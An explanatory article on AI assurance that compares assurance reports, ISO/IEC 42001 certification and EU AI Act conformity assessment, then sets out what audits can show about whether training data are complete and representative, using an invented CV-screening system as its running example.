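# AI assurance: what audits of training data, explanations of decisions and legal checks can and cannot establish

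## What is AI assurance?

AI assurance is the work of gathering evidence about an artificial intelligence system, judging that evidence against stated criteria, and reporting the conclusion and the degree of confidence in it to people who have to rely on the system. The term comes from accountancy, where an investor who cannot inspect a company's books reads the opinion of an auditor who has inspected them. Specialists in cyber security and quality management later adopted the term. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as work that "measures, evaluates and communicates" the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means collecting data on how a system performs, evaluating means comparing the results with agreed benchmarks, and communicating means reporting the findings to the people concerned.

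Those people usually cannot inspect the system themselves. They may lack the expertise, or the provider may not give them access. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, pointed out in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) that people's trust in a system can therefore differ from its trustworthiness. A buyer may trust a system that does not deserve it, or avoid one that does. Assurance is supposed to help people trust systems only as much as they deserve.

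In an invented example, a software company (the provider) sells a system that screens CVs. An employer with offices in Germany, New York City and Singapore (the deployer) uses it to choose whom to interview. The provider started with training data consisting of 1,000,000 past job applications, each marked with whether a recruiter had invited the applicant to interview. A computer program repeatedly adjusted the numbers inside a mathematical function until the function's results came close to the recruiters' choices. The finished function, called the model, takes a new CV and returns an output, here a score from 0 to 100.

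The system includes the model, the software that extracts text from a PDF, the cut-off score, and the screen on which a recruiter sees the ranking. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. If the recruiter never reads CVs that score below the cut-off, the score is a decision rather than a recommendation.

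The provider tells the employer that the system is trustworthy. Nobody can check that sentence as it stands.

### The parts of assurance

Assurance needs a claim, criteria, evidence, an assessor, a conclusion, and a reader who relies on it. Engineers start from the claim. The final draft of an international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A claim is a true-false statement that some well-defined property stays within limits, with limited uncertainty, for a certain time and under stated conditions. "The system works well" is too vague to qualify, but "From January to June, the system scored at least 99% of German-language CVs within ten seconds" meets the definition, even though it would matter to few applicants.

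Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the claim. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is accountants' general standard for checking things other than past financial statements, such as a sustainability report or a firm's compliance with a law. The board illustrates the need for criteria with the example of customer satisfaction. One assessor might count complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, while another might count repeat purchases within three months, and they could reach different verdicts on the same business without either making a mistake. The board therefore asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and that the report's readers can see.

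The IAASB calls the quantity of evidence "sufficiency" and its quality "appropriateness". A million past job applications provide plenty of evidence about whom recruiters invited to interview, but poor evidence about who would have done the job well, because nobody observed the rejected applicants at work.

An assurance engagement has at least three parties: the party responsible for the thing being examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the intended users of the report. It differs from consultancy because the practitioner writes for those users, while a consultant generally works only for the client's benefit. The practitioner also remains responsible for choosing the procedures.

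The practitioner states the conclusion in a written report. If the practitioner finds a serious fault, the conclusion is qualified ("except for ...") when the fault is contained and adverse when it is pervasive. A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw. An assessor may well be in this position if a provider withholds its training data.

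### Who does the checking

Assessments are usually labelled by the assessor's relation to the object being assessed. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), another international vocabulary, defines three types. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the organisation that provides the object or is itself the object, as when a provider tests its own CV system. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the object, as when an employer tries the system before buying it. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object, as when an unconnected laboratory tests the system.

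An outside consultant who carries out an internal audit on the provider's behalf, and under its control, is still performing a first-party assessment. Kim and colleagues define a third party more loosely, as anyone outside the team designing, developing and deploying the system. Readers of a report labelled "third-party" therefore need to know which definition the assessor used. This matters because the CDEI expected that suppliers' business interests would often make first- and second-party assurance too weak to justify trust.

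### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assessors can also examine the same claim to different depths. Accountants recognise two levels, which differ in what the IAASB calls engagement risk, the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects", with the law in question. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk, does less work and states the conclusion negatively: based on the procedures performed, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity has not complied.

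Suppose the provider states that no application appears twice in its training data. Duplicates may be likely because people reapply (inherent risk). The provider's own clean-up program may miss them (control risk), and so may the assessor's procedures (detection risk). The assessor directly influences only the detection risk. In a limited engagement, the assessor might interview the data team and ask whether the yearly totals look plausible. For reasonable assurance, the assessor would more likely test the clean-up program and search many records for repeats.

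The IAASB holds that the level of assurance cannot ordinarily be quantified, and that even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, because practitioners test selectively, use judgement, and often rely on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance has a low threshold, since the work need only be likely to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". The practitioner must tell readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and must summarise the work done. That summary is worth reading carefully, because an assessor who looked at very little can truthfully report that nothing came to their attention.

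### The 2021 proposal for independent audit

Financial audit was also the model for the "Independent Audit of AI Systems" that Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed in July 2021 in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The twenty authors came from universities, NASA, the insurer Swiss Re, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and elsewhere. A survey of 84 sets of ethical principles for AI had found transparency in 73, but they argued that such principles, though worthy, gave little practical help to anyone designing or using a system. They wanted something that outsiders could enforce, and organised it under three headings.

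The first heading was prospective assessment, in which developers and operators identify what could go wrong and for whom before a system goes into use, and find acceptable ways to reduce the danger. Existing standards rank harms by probability and severity. These assessments cover risk in general, so datasheets, which are standard descriptions of a training dataset, are one source among several. The others are documentation of the model, stress tests, mathematical verification of well-understood features, and the views of the people affected.

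Falco and colleagues next proposed an audit trail based on an aircraft's flight data recorder. A medical device, for example, would keep a time-stamped record of every keypress and its sensor readings. They did not expect the recorder alone to explain an accident. Investigators also take testimony and examine physical evidence, then interpret all of it.

Adherence, the last of the three, meant following the rules of each jurisdiction, defined by both place and sector. A robot in an assisted-living home might fall under both a city's privacy rules and healthcare regulation. The paper proposed a national oversight board for each industry, with local committees where needed. Insurers, courts and government agencies would handle enforcement. An insurer, for example, could refuse to cover a system whose owner had no risk assessment and no logs.

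Auditors would work from binary rules, with "compliant" and "non-compliant" as the only answers. Two auditors with the same evidence should then agree, but whoever writes the rules has to make the judgements that auditors would otherwise make. "The employer keeps a record of every score for one year" is easy to answer with yes or no. For "The training data represent the applicants", somebody must first decide which applicants and characteristics to consider, and how large a mismatch to tolerate.

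Audits of training data, explanations of decisions, and checks against local law only partly match this scheme. An audit of training data covers one part of the prospective assessment and leaves out most other risks. An explanation has to give the reason for a decision, which may be missing from an audit trail that records, for example, that version 2.1 of the model gave a certain CV a score of 38 on a certain day. Only the legal check closely matches its counterpart, adherence. Falco and colleagues also concentrated on financial trading and life-critical uses in fields such as transport and healthcare, rather than on hiring, and they set aside effects on social justice. They acknowledged that their framework still needed testing on working systems.

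### Compliance, open-ended risk and unsettled words

The CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of assurance by whether people already know what to ask. When they do, they can use compliance assurance, which compares a system with an existing standard to get a yes-or-no answer. The CDEI's examples include compliance audits and certification, in which a body formally attests that requirements are met. Risk assurance is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it might do. Its methods include impact assessments and red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. The CDEI considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance but optional in risk assurance, where they mainly contribute expertise.

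It also placed bias audits under risk. In the classic version, researchers submit two CVs of equal merit, one under a white British-sounding name and one under a South Asian-sounding name, and compare the responses. The same test could reveal a fault in the CV-screening system that no rule had anticipated. Once a law sets the measure and the threshold, however, the test becomes a compliance check, so whether an audit falls under risk or compliance depends as much on the current rules as on the method.

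The CDEI held that standards can give assessors a common language even where they cannot settle the answer, as European data-protection law has done for privacy risk. The UK government later wrote that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Taken strictly, that would exclude much open-ended risk work from assurance, which accountants might accept because they require suitable criteria. The CDEI's view fits AI better for now. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) described technical standards for AI systems and their assurance as still developing.

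The vocabulary, like the standards, is unsettled. ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) reports on a conference of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, where Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute said that AI assurance had no fixed definition. A representative of the British Standards Institution said that his organisation typically used the term "conformity assessment" instead. For *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (2024), Houghton and King surveyed 1,347 UK business leaders and managers about what to call the processes that make sure AI works and is used as intended. Only 10% preferred "AI assurance", which an interviewee in finance found "too woolly", while 30% preferred "AI governance". Half of those surveyed thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" meant different things.

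Researchers also distinguish audits from assurance in different ways. For Kim and colleagues, an audit looks at outcomes, usually after a system is in use, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also examines how the system is built, continues throughout its life, and helps its makers improve it. They acknowledge that other scholars use "audit" for all of this. An assessor who helps makers improve a system resembles what accountants would call a consultant. The IAASB allows recommendations in an assurance report but requires them to be clearly separate from the conclusion. ISO/IEC defines an audit more plainly, as a process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object fulfils specified requirements. By that definition, an audit is one way of producing assurance.

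### From "trustworthy" to three claims

Szpruch also told the accountants that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly where and how its owner will use it. Taking that use into account, the employer can replace the provider's claim that the system is "trustworthy" with statements that an assessor could find true or false. The system and the figures here are invented.

1. For each type of job, the share of women in the 1,000,000 training applications lies within five percentage points of their share among the employer's applicants last year, in Germany, in New York City and in Singapore alike.
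2. For every applicant rejected since 1 January, the employer holds a time-stamped record of the CV, the model version, the score and any human intervention, and the main reason that the employer gave the applicant did affect the score: changing that item alone would have raised it.
3. On 1 December 2026, the employer's use of the system met every requirement on a dated list of the hiring, data-protection and AI rules in force in each of the three places.

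An assessor can test the claim about data by counting, provided that both sets of records show applicants' sex. Somebody has to defend the choice of a five-point margin, and the claim leaves out age, disability and everything else about the applicants. To test the claim about decisions, the assessor needs the employer's logs and access to the same version of the model, so that they can alter a CV and score it again. For the legal claim, the assessor needs a lawyer in each place, may get three different answers, and must start again when the rules or the system change. None of the three claims covers whether people with high scores turn out to be good at the job, which would need a fourth claim and evidence from after they were hired.

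## How does assurance differ from certification and conformity assessment?

An employer that asks the provider of the CV-screening system for proof is likely to get a document the provider already has, such as an accountant's assurance report, a certificate naming an ISO standard, or a declaration that the system conforms to EU law. Such a document will seldom address the employer's own three claims. The three kinds of document also cover different things, although salespeople use "assured", "certified" and "conforming" almost interchangeably. Only the declaration affects whether the provider may sell the system in the EU.

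Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. It can end in certification, where an independent body issues a statement. Assurance overlaps with both, but an assurance report also gives a level of confidence, and what the CDEI calls risk assurance can start without specified requirements.

### The steps of a conformity assessment

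In November 2001 the ISO committee responsible for this vocabulary adopted the "functional approach", which divides every conformity assessment into the same steps. For example, an assessor might have to show that version 2.1 of the CV system scores at least 99% of German-language CVs within ten seconds.

In selection, the assessor plans the work by deciding which version and settings to examine, which test procedure to follow and how to draw a sample, say 200 CVs taken at random from last June's German applications. In determination, a technician gathers the facts by running the 200 CVs through the system, and finds that it scored 199 of them, or 99.5%, in time.

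The next step is review, in which someone considers whether the sample and the results can support a conclusion. The sample of 200 CVs is too small, because a system that scored only 98.5% of CVs in time over the long run would still manage 199 or more out of 200 about one time in five. The reviewer therefore asks for a larger sample. This time the system scores 1,988 CVs out of 2,000 in time (99.4%), and the worse system would do at least that well less than one time in a thousand. In product certification, the reviewer must be someone who took no part in the earlier steps.

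The assessor can now decide that the system meets the requirement and issue a statement saying so, which is called attestation. Surveillance repeats some of the steps to keep the statement valid. For example, the assessor might run the timing test every quarter, or whenever the provider releases a new version. Without surveillance, the statement covers only version 2.1 as it was on the day of the test.

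Testing, inspection and auditing are all forms of determination. A tester measures a characteristic by a set procedure, as the technician did. An inspector examines an object and checks it against detailed requirements, or uses professional judgement to decide whether it meets general ones. For example, an inspector might judge whether the recruiter's screen shows clearly that a computer produced the score. Auditors can examine any object, but certifiers of management systems depend on them most.

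Declaration, certification and accreditation are forms of attestation. In a declaration, a maker issues the statement about its own product. In certification, an independent body issues it. Accreditation is a statement that an assessment body is competent to test, inspect or certify. A laboratory that tests a CV-screening system can therefore be accredited in this vocabulary, but the system itself cannot.

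A maker's own declaration can therefore fully count as conformity assessment, provided the maker has gone through the steps. Calling something a conformity assessment doesn't mean that it was independent.

Some of these terms have other meanings elsewhere. In accounting, an "attestation engagement" is one in which someone other than the practitioner, usually the company, measures the subject against the criteria, and the practitioner then checks the result. In the UK government's account of assurance, "evaluation" means comparing results with benchmarks. According to *Evaluation*, an entry in the glossary of the EU railway agency (ERA), ISO/IEC's standard for product certifiers uses the word for selection and determination together. A product certifier who has finished "evaluation" in this sense has yet to review it or reach a decision.

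The table compares typical examples of the three documents.

| | Assurance report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | EU AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Whatever the engagement covers, such as one claim about a dataset | An organisation's AI management system, within a stated scope | A particular high-risk AI system, and its provider's quality management system |
| Criteria | A law, a standard or the company's own policy, if suitable and visible to readers | The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems and for quality management |
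| Assessor | An independent practitioner | A certification body | The provider or a notified body, depending on the system |
| Output | A written conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance | A certificate | The provider's EU declaration of conformity and CE marking, plus a certificate if a notified body took part |
| Legal effect | None on sale, unless a law or contract calls for the report | No presumption of compliance with the AI Act | A condition of sale once the high-risk rules apply |
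| Duration | Covers a stated date or period | Usually three years, with surveillance audits | Until a substantial modification; a notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the system |

### A certificate for a management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation governs the AI it develops, provides or uses. The organisation must assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect people and society, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and documentation. The organisation records which controls it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

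A certifier who audits the provider against this standard asks whether the provider has a procedure for checking data and whether its staff follow it. The audit doesn't require anyone to count the women among the 1,000,000 training applications. Suppose the provider's policy allows a mismatch of ten percentage points between the training data and the employer's applicants. Staff measure a mismatch of eight points, record it and approve the data. The certifier may find nothing wrong with that, although the employer's claim, which allows a mismatch of only five points, is false.

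A provider may also limit the certificate's scope to the management system of one office or product line, and the team that built the CV screener may work in another.

The certificate normally runs for three years. The certifier first audits the organisation in two stages, returns at least once a year for surveillance, and carries out a new audit before the certificate expires. These rules come from a standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they work out the time an audit needs. ISO/IEC 42006 is addressed to certifiers, so a provider cannot be certified to it for its own AI. An accreditation body can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

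### Who assesses high-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, makes conformity assessment a condition of selling systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to products, such as medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democracy. A system that filters job applications and scores candidates falls under employment.

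High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and security. Article 17 also requires the provider to run a quality management system. The conformity assessment covers both.

For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider does the assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine the CV screener before an employer buys it. The European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's provision on these procedures, calls this "internal control", and Annex VI describes it. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17, then examines its own technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration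 of conformity and affixes the CE marking, the maker's statement that a product meets EU requirements.

If the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards covering the requirements, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out such assessments. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body unless it has applied "common specifications", the Commission's substitute for missing standards. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

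The notified body's procedure goes much further than internal control. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the body assesses the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. It can demand further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways to check compliance. If the training data fail the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before reapplying. A successful provider receives a certificate, must report changes that could affect compliance, and undergoes periodic audits.

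Manufacturers of products covered by Annex I follow the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI requirements added. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

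In ISO/IEC's terms, the procedure for the CV screener is a first-party assessment, the kind that the CDEI expected would often be too weak to justify trust. The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and the other Annex III areas, taking into account how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Capacity has little to do with how much harm a hiring system can cause, so allowing self-assessment does not mean that officials have found such systems safe.

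A substantial modification requires a new assessment under either procedure. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The provider could retrain the CV screener every month without a new assessment if it had set out the changes and their possible effects on performance in advance.

### Dates and standards in late 2026

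None of these procedures is compulsory yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the date is now 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they delayed the rules because the standards and the national authorities that had to supervise the system were not ready on time.

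The same regulation clarifies a grace period for high-risk systems. A provider that lawfully placed at least one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date may keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until the design changes significantly. The invented employer is already using the CV screener in December 2026, so the provider might sell that version for years without ever assessing it under the Act.

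Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into something an engineer can follow. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Under Article 40, once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that anyone who follows it complies with the legal requirements it covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended the deadline to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both deadlines.

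By October 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286:2026, which covers the quality management systems required by Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Article 17 also requires procedures for risk management, for monitoring systems after sale and for reporting serious incidents, so the standard relates to other parts of the Act. Meeting it does not establish that a particular system's data, logs or accuracy are good enough. Standards on those subjects were still in development.

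EN 18286 gives a provider of hiring software a useful, agreed way to organise its compliance work, but the provider must still decide for itself what the technical requirements mean for its product. For that provider, the change is smaller than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says the standard "changes everything". If the high-risk rules applied today, makers of biometric systems could not choose internal control by relying on EN 18286, because Article 43 makes that choice depend on standards that cover the technical requirements.

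An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not a substitute for conformity with EN 18286, as Adam Leon Smith explained at the draft stage in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In May 2024 the AI Office, the Commission's department for the AI Act, indicated that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final law, and the standard stayed outside the harmonisation process. EN 18286 also has a different purpose, since it defines "quality" as compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. Providers cannot choose which legal duties to meet, so they cannot select from a list of controls as they can under ISO/IEC 42001. They may still be able to reuse their ISO/IEC 42001 work, because the draft included annexes showing how the two standards' structures correspond.

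Who writes these standards has become contentious because they will do much to determine what compliance means in practice. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that the Commission was doing too little to make the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, given that private bodies write the standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she suggested ways for the Commission to press those bodies for more openness, which her office announced two days later in *Commission asked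 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Approving a quality system without examining the product

A case about breast implants shows what can go wrong when an assessor concentrates on a manufacturer's procedures. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants filled with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. According to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, the work of PIP's notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, included auditing PIP's quality management system, examining the product's design, and carrying out surveillance. The implants carried the CE marking throughout. A French court later convicted PIP's founder and several managers of fraud.

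Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed after French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using approved silicone.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law on medical devices had required of TÜV. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies were there to protect patients, but held that national law governed when a patient could claim damages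 from one.

A careful fraud produces few warning signs, so it may never trigger a duty that depends on them. PIP's implants did not match the design the notified body had approved, and documents about that design could not reveal the difference. Evidence from outside those documents, such as an invoice or a sample of the gel, could have revealed it.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, consider what the judgment means for private certification generally as well as for medical devices. The judgment interprets an older directive, so it does not settle what a notified body must do under the AI Act. The same gap can arise in software, even without fraud. For example, the CV provider's documentation might describe 1,000,000 past applications, which staff have checked and approved. A developer under pressure then adds 300,000 CVs from a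 purchased database and trains the version that goes on sale. An auditor who samples policies, training records and approval forms will find them in order, but an assessor who counts the rows in the data file will find 1,300,000.

Annex VII partly addresses this problem by letting a notified body see the data and run its own tests. After issuing the certificate, the body must periodically audit the quality management system, but further tests of the AI system are optional. None of this applies to the CV screener, because its provider assesses it alone.

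### What the employer may infer about the CV screener

An assurance report supports only the conclusion its author signed. If an independent practitioner gives reasonable assurance on the employer's claim about the share of women in the training data, the employer has good evidence for that claim. If the report covers only the provider's "AI governance controls", it may contain no evidence about the applications. The employer can't tell from the title what a report establishes, so it has to read the subject, the criteria, the level of assurance and the dates.

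The employer may infer from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that a certifier found a working management system within the stated scope. It should check that the scope includes development of the CV screener and that an accreditation body has recognised the certifier for this standard. A certified provider is more likely to have records that an assessor could test, but the certificate does not establish any of the employer's three claims. A certificate against EN 18286 would be better evidence of the provider's preparations for the AI Act, but no better evidence of whether the scores are sound.

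In an EU declaration of conformity, the provider states that a particular system meets the AI Act's requirements, including those on data and logging. Signing it makes the provider responsible for that statement, and an authority can hold the provider to it. An employer can't infer from the declaration that anyone else has checked the system, and it doesn't cover the hiring rules of New York City or Singapore. A provider that offers a declaration in December 2026 is doing so before it has to, and a provider without one after December 2027 may still be within the law if the grace period covers its system.

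A seller may also claim that an EU notified body has approved the CV screener under the AI Act. The Act provides no such procedure for hiring software, so the employer should ask to see the certificate and check what it covers, which may be a management system or another product. If the employer wants an independent count of the training applications, it will have to commission one or make it a condition of the purchase.

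## Can an audit show that training data are complete and representative?

A dataset can be complete only for some population and some purpose. Suppose the CV screener's 1,000,000 training applications are all those that 80 firms in the United States and Germany received between 2017 and 2023. They are then complete as a record of those firms' recruitment. But the employer needs a system that works for applicants to its own offices, and the file contains nobody from Singapore. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) pointed out that the word "representative" raises similar questions about which population the data should match, on which characteristics, and how to measure the match.

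Once somebody has answered those questions, an audit can show that the data match a named population on chosen characteristics, within a margin of error. It can often show a mismatch more decisively. It cannot show that the data are complete in general, and some of the most important gaps cannot be detected from the file alone.

### What Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259 require

The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires a high-risk system's training and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible ..." for the system's intended purpose. The data must have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must take account of the geographical setting as far as the purpose requires. A provider can combine several datasets to meet these requirements.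 *Recital 67*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, applies the same wording to labels, which in the CV screener show whom recruiters invited.

An earlier draft had no such qualifiers and required data to be representative, free of errors and complete. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) described that draft and remarked that the practical meaning of these requirements was often unclear. Any file of a million job applications will contain errors, so lawmakers had good reason to add "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". But the article sets no threshold for either, so the provider has to choose and defend one.

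Engineers can use ISO/IEC 5259, a series of standards on data quality for machine learning. Its second part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists measures of accuracy, completeness, balance, representativeness and other characteristics. It defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made", and leaves organisations to set acceptance criteria that suit their use of the data. CEN adopted the text unchanged in May 2025, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) records, but as of October 2026 following it gave no presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

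Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, tried to turn these measures into working software. Most of the completeness measures count blank cells. If 30,000 of the 1,000,000 applications lack a postcode, that column is 97% complete. An applicant who is missing from the file leaves no blank cell, so a file with no data on Singapore can still score 100% for completeness. The representativeness ratio was among the measures they could not automate, because it needs an expert's judgement. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality in Light of EU Regulatory Requirements* (2026) interprets "completeness" in the AI Act more broadly than data engineers usually do, to include coverage of populations.

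A European standard may eventually help auditors judge whether training data are complete and representative. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, describes a planned standard, prEN 18284, with metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness.

### Reading the documentation

An auditor usually starts with the datasheet, a kind of document that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. In it, a dataset's creators answer a standard set of questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and which uses it suits. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* extended the idea to a "data card" linked to Article 10 of the EU AI Act.

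For the CV screener, a good datasheet would list the firms, countries and years, and explain that the label records an invitation to interview. The auditor could rule out Singapore from the datasheet alone. But the provider writes the datasheet, so the auditor must also check it against the data file by counting rows, checking dates and tracing a sample of applications back to the firms that supplied them.

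Many datasets have no such document. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that the industry often treats documenting data as time-consuming and optional. Without one, an auditor who arrives two years later may find that nobody remembers why 40,000 applications were dropped during cleaning.

### Comparing the data with a reference population

The employer's first claim uses last year's applicants as its reference population and allows women's share to differ by up to five percentage points. Suppose women sent 24% of the training applications for software jobs, and made up 22% of the employer's applicants for those jobs last year in Germany, 33% in New York City and 28% in Singapore. The gaps are two, nine and four points, so the claim is false for New York.

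The claim that the training data are representative by sex holds for software jobs in Singapore, although the data include no Singaporean applications. The auditor counted correctly, but the claim covers only sex. Applicants in two countries can include the same share of women and still differ in schooling, languages and career paths.

A comparison can include more characteristics. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) treats a dataset as more representative the closer it is to a target population. In its example, the target is 30% male and 70% young. A dataset that is 25% male and 60% young differs by 5 and 10 percentage points, which gives a total distance of 0.15.

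A dataset can have a distance of zero from its targets and still have a serious gap. If the targets are 30% male and 70% young, a dataset made up of 30% older men and 70% young women meets both exactly but contains no young men.

The choice of reference population also involves a judgement about fairness. If the employer's advertisements discourage women from applying, last year's applicants include too few women, and training data that match those applicants will have the same shortage. An auditor could compare the data with the qualified workforce instead, but would then be testing a different claim from the one the employer made.

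### Coverage of combinations

To find missing young men, the auditor has to count records by combinations of attributes, such as age and sex. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, define the coverage of a combination as the number of records that match it. The auditor sets a minimum and lists the combinations that fall below it. For this minimum, they cite a statistical rule of thumb of about 30. Their programs report only the broadest gaps, because a dataset with too few widowed Hispanic people must also have too few widowed Hispanic women.

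They tried this on 6,889 criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected while investigating COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They checked whether each value of sex, age group, race and marital status, and each combination of these values, had at least ten records. Every value had enough records on its own, but they found 65 gaps among the combinations that were not part of a broader gap. Of these, 19 involved only two characteristics. For example, the data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had offended more than once, so a model could easily have learned that all widowed Hispanic people reoffend.

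To measure how much a gap could matter, Asudeh and colleagues then trained a simple model without any of the file's 100 Hispanic women and tested it on 20 of them. Its accuracy was below 50% for those women and 76% overall. As the researchers added the other 80 women back to the training data in stages, accuracy for the group rose and overall accuracy stayed at 76%. Twenty people are too few for a precise result, and the researchers inferred reoffending from a count of earlier offences. Still, the experiment shows that a model with respectable overall accuracy can perform very poorly for one group.

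Representativeness and coverage can conflict. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, a representative sample of 1,000 contains about ten of its members, below a minimum of 30. A provider who adds more of them improves coverage but makes the sample less representative, so an auditor should report the two separately.

A million records is not always a lot. Eight characteristics with five possible values each produce 390,625 combinations, so even if a million training applications were spread evenly, each combination would have only two or three. Some combinations are impossible or irrelevant, and someone who knows the subject must decide which ones matter.

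### The chance of meeting an unseen combination

An auditor can still estimate how often the system will meet a combination that the file lacks altogether. Suppose that 12,000 of the 1,000,000 applications have a combination of the eight characteristics that occurs only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next applicant from the same population has an unseen combination is

12,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.012, or about 1.2%.

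To see why, we can take one application out of the file and look for its combination among the other 999,999. We will fail to find it only if the application is one of the 12,000 whose combination occurs once. If each application in turn had been the last to arrive, 1.2% of them would have brought a new combination, and the next application should be about as likely to bring one. *Good–Turing for neighborhoods* (Yi, 2026) also holds out one record at a time but looks for similar records instead of identical ones, which is often more useful for CVs.

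The estimate is precise when its assumptions hold. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at a little over 0.6 divided by the number of records. For a million records, the typical error, which is the square root of that figure, is at most about 0.08 percentage points.

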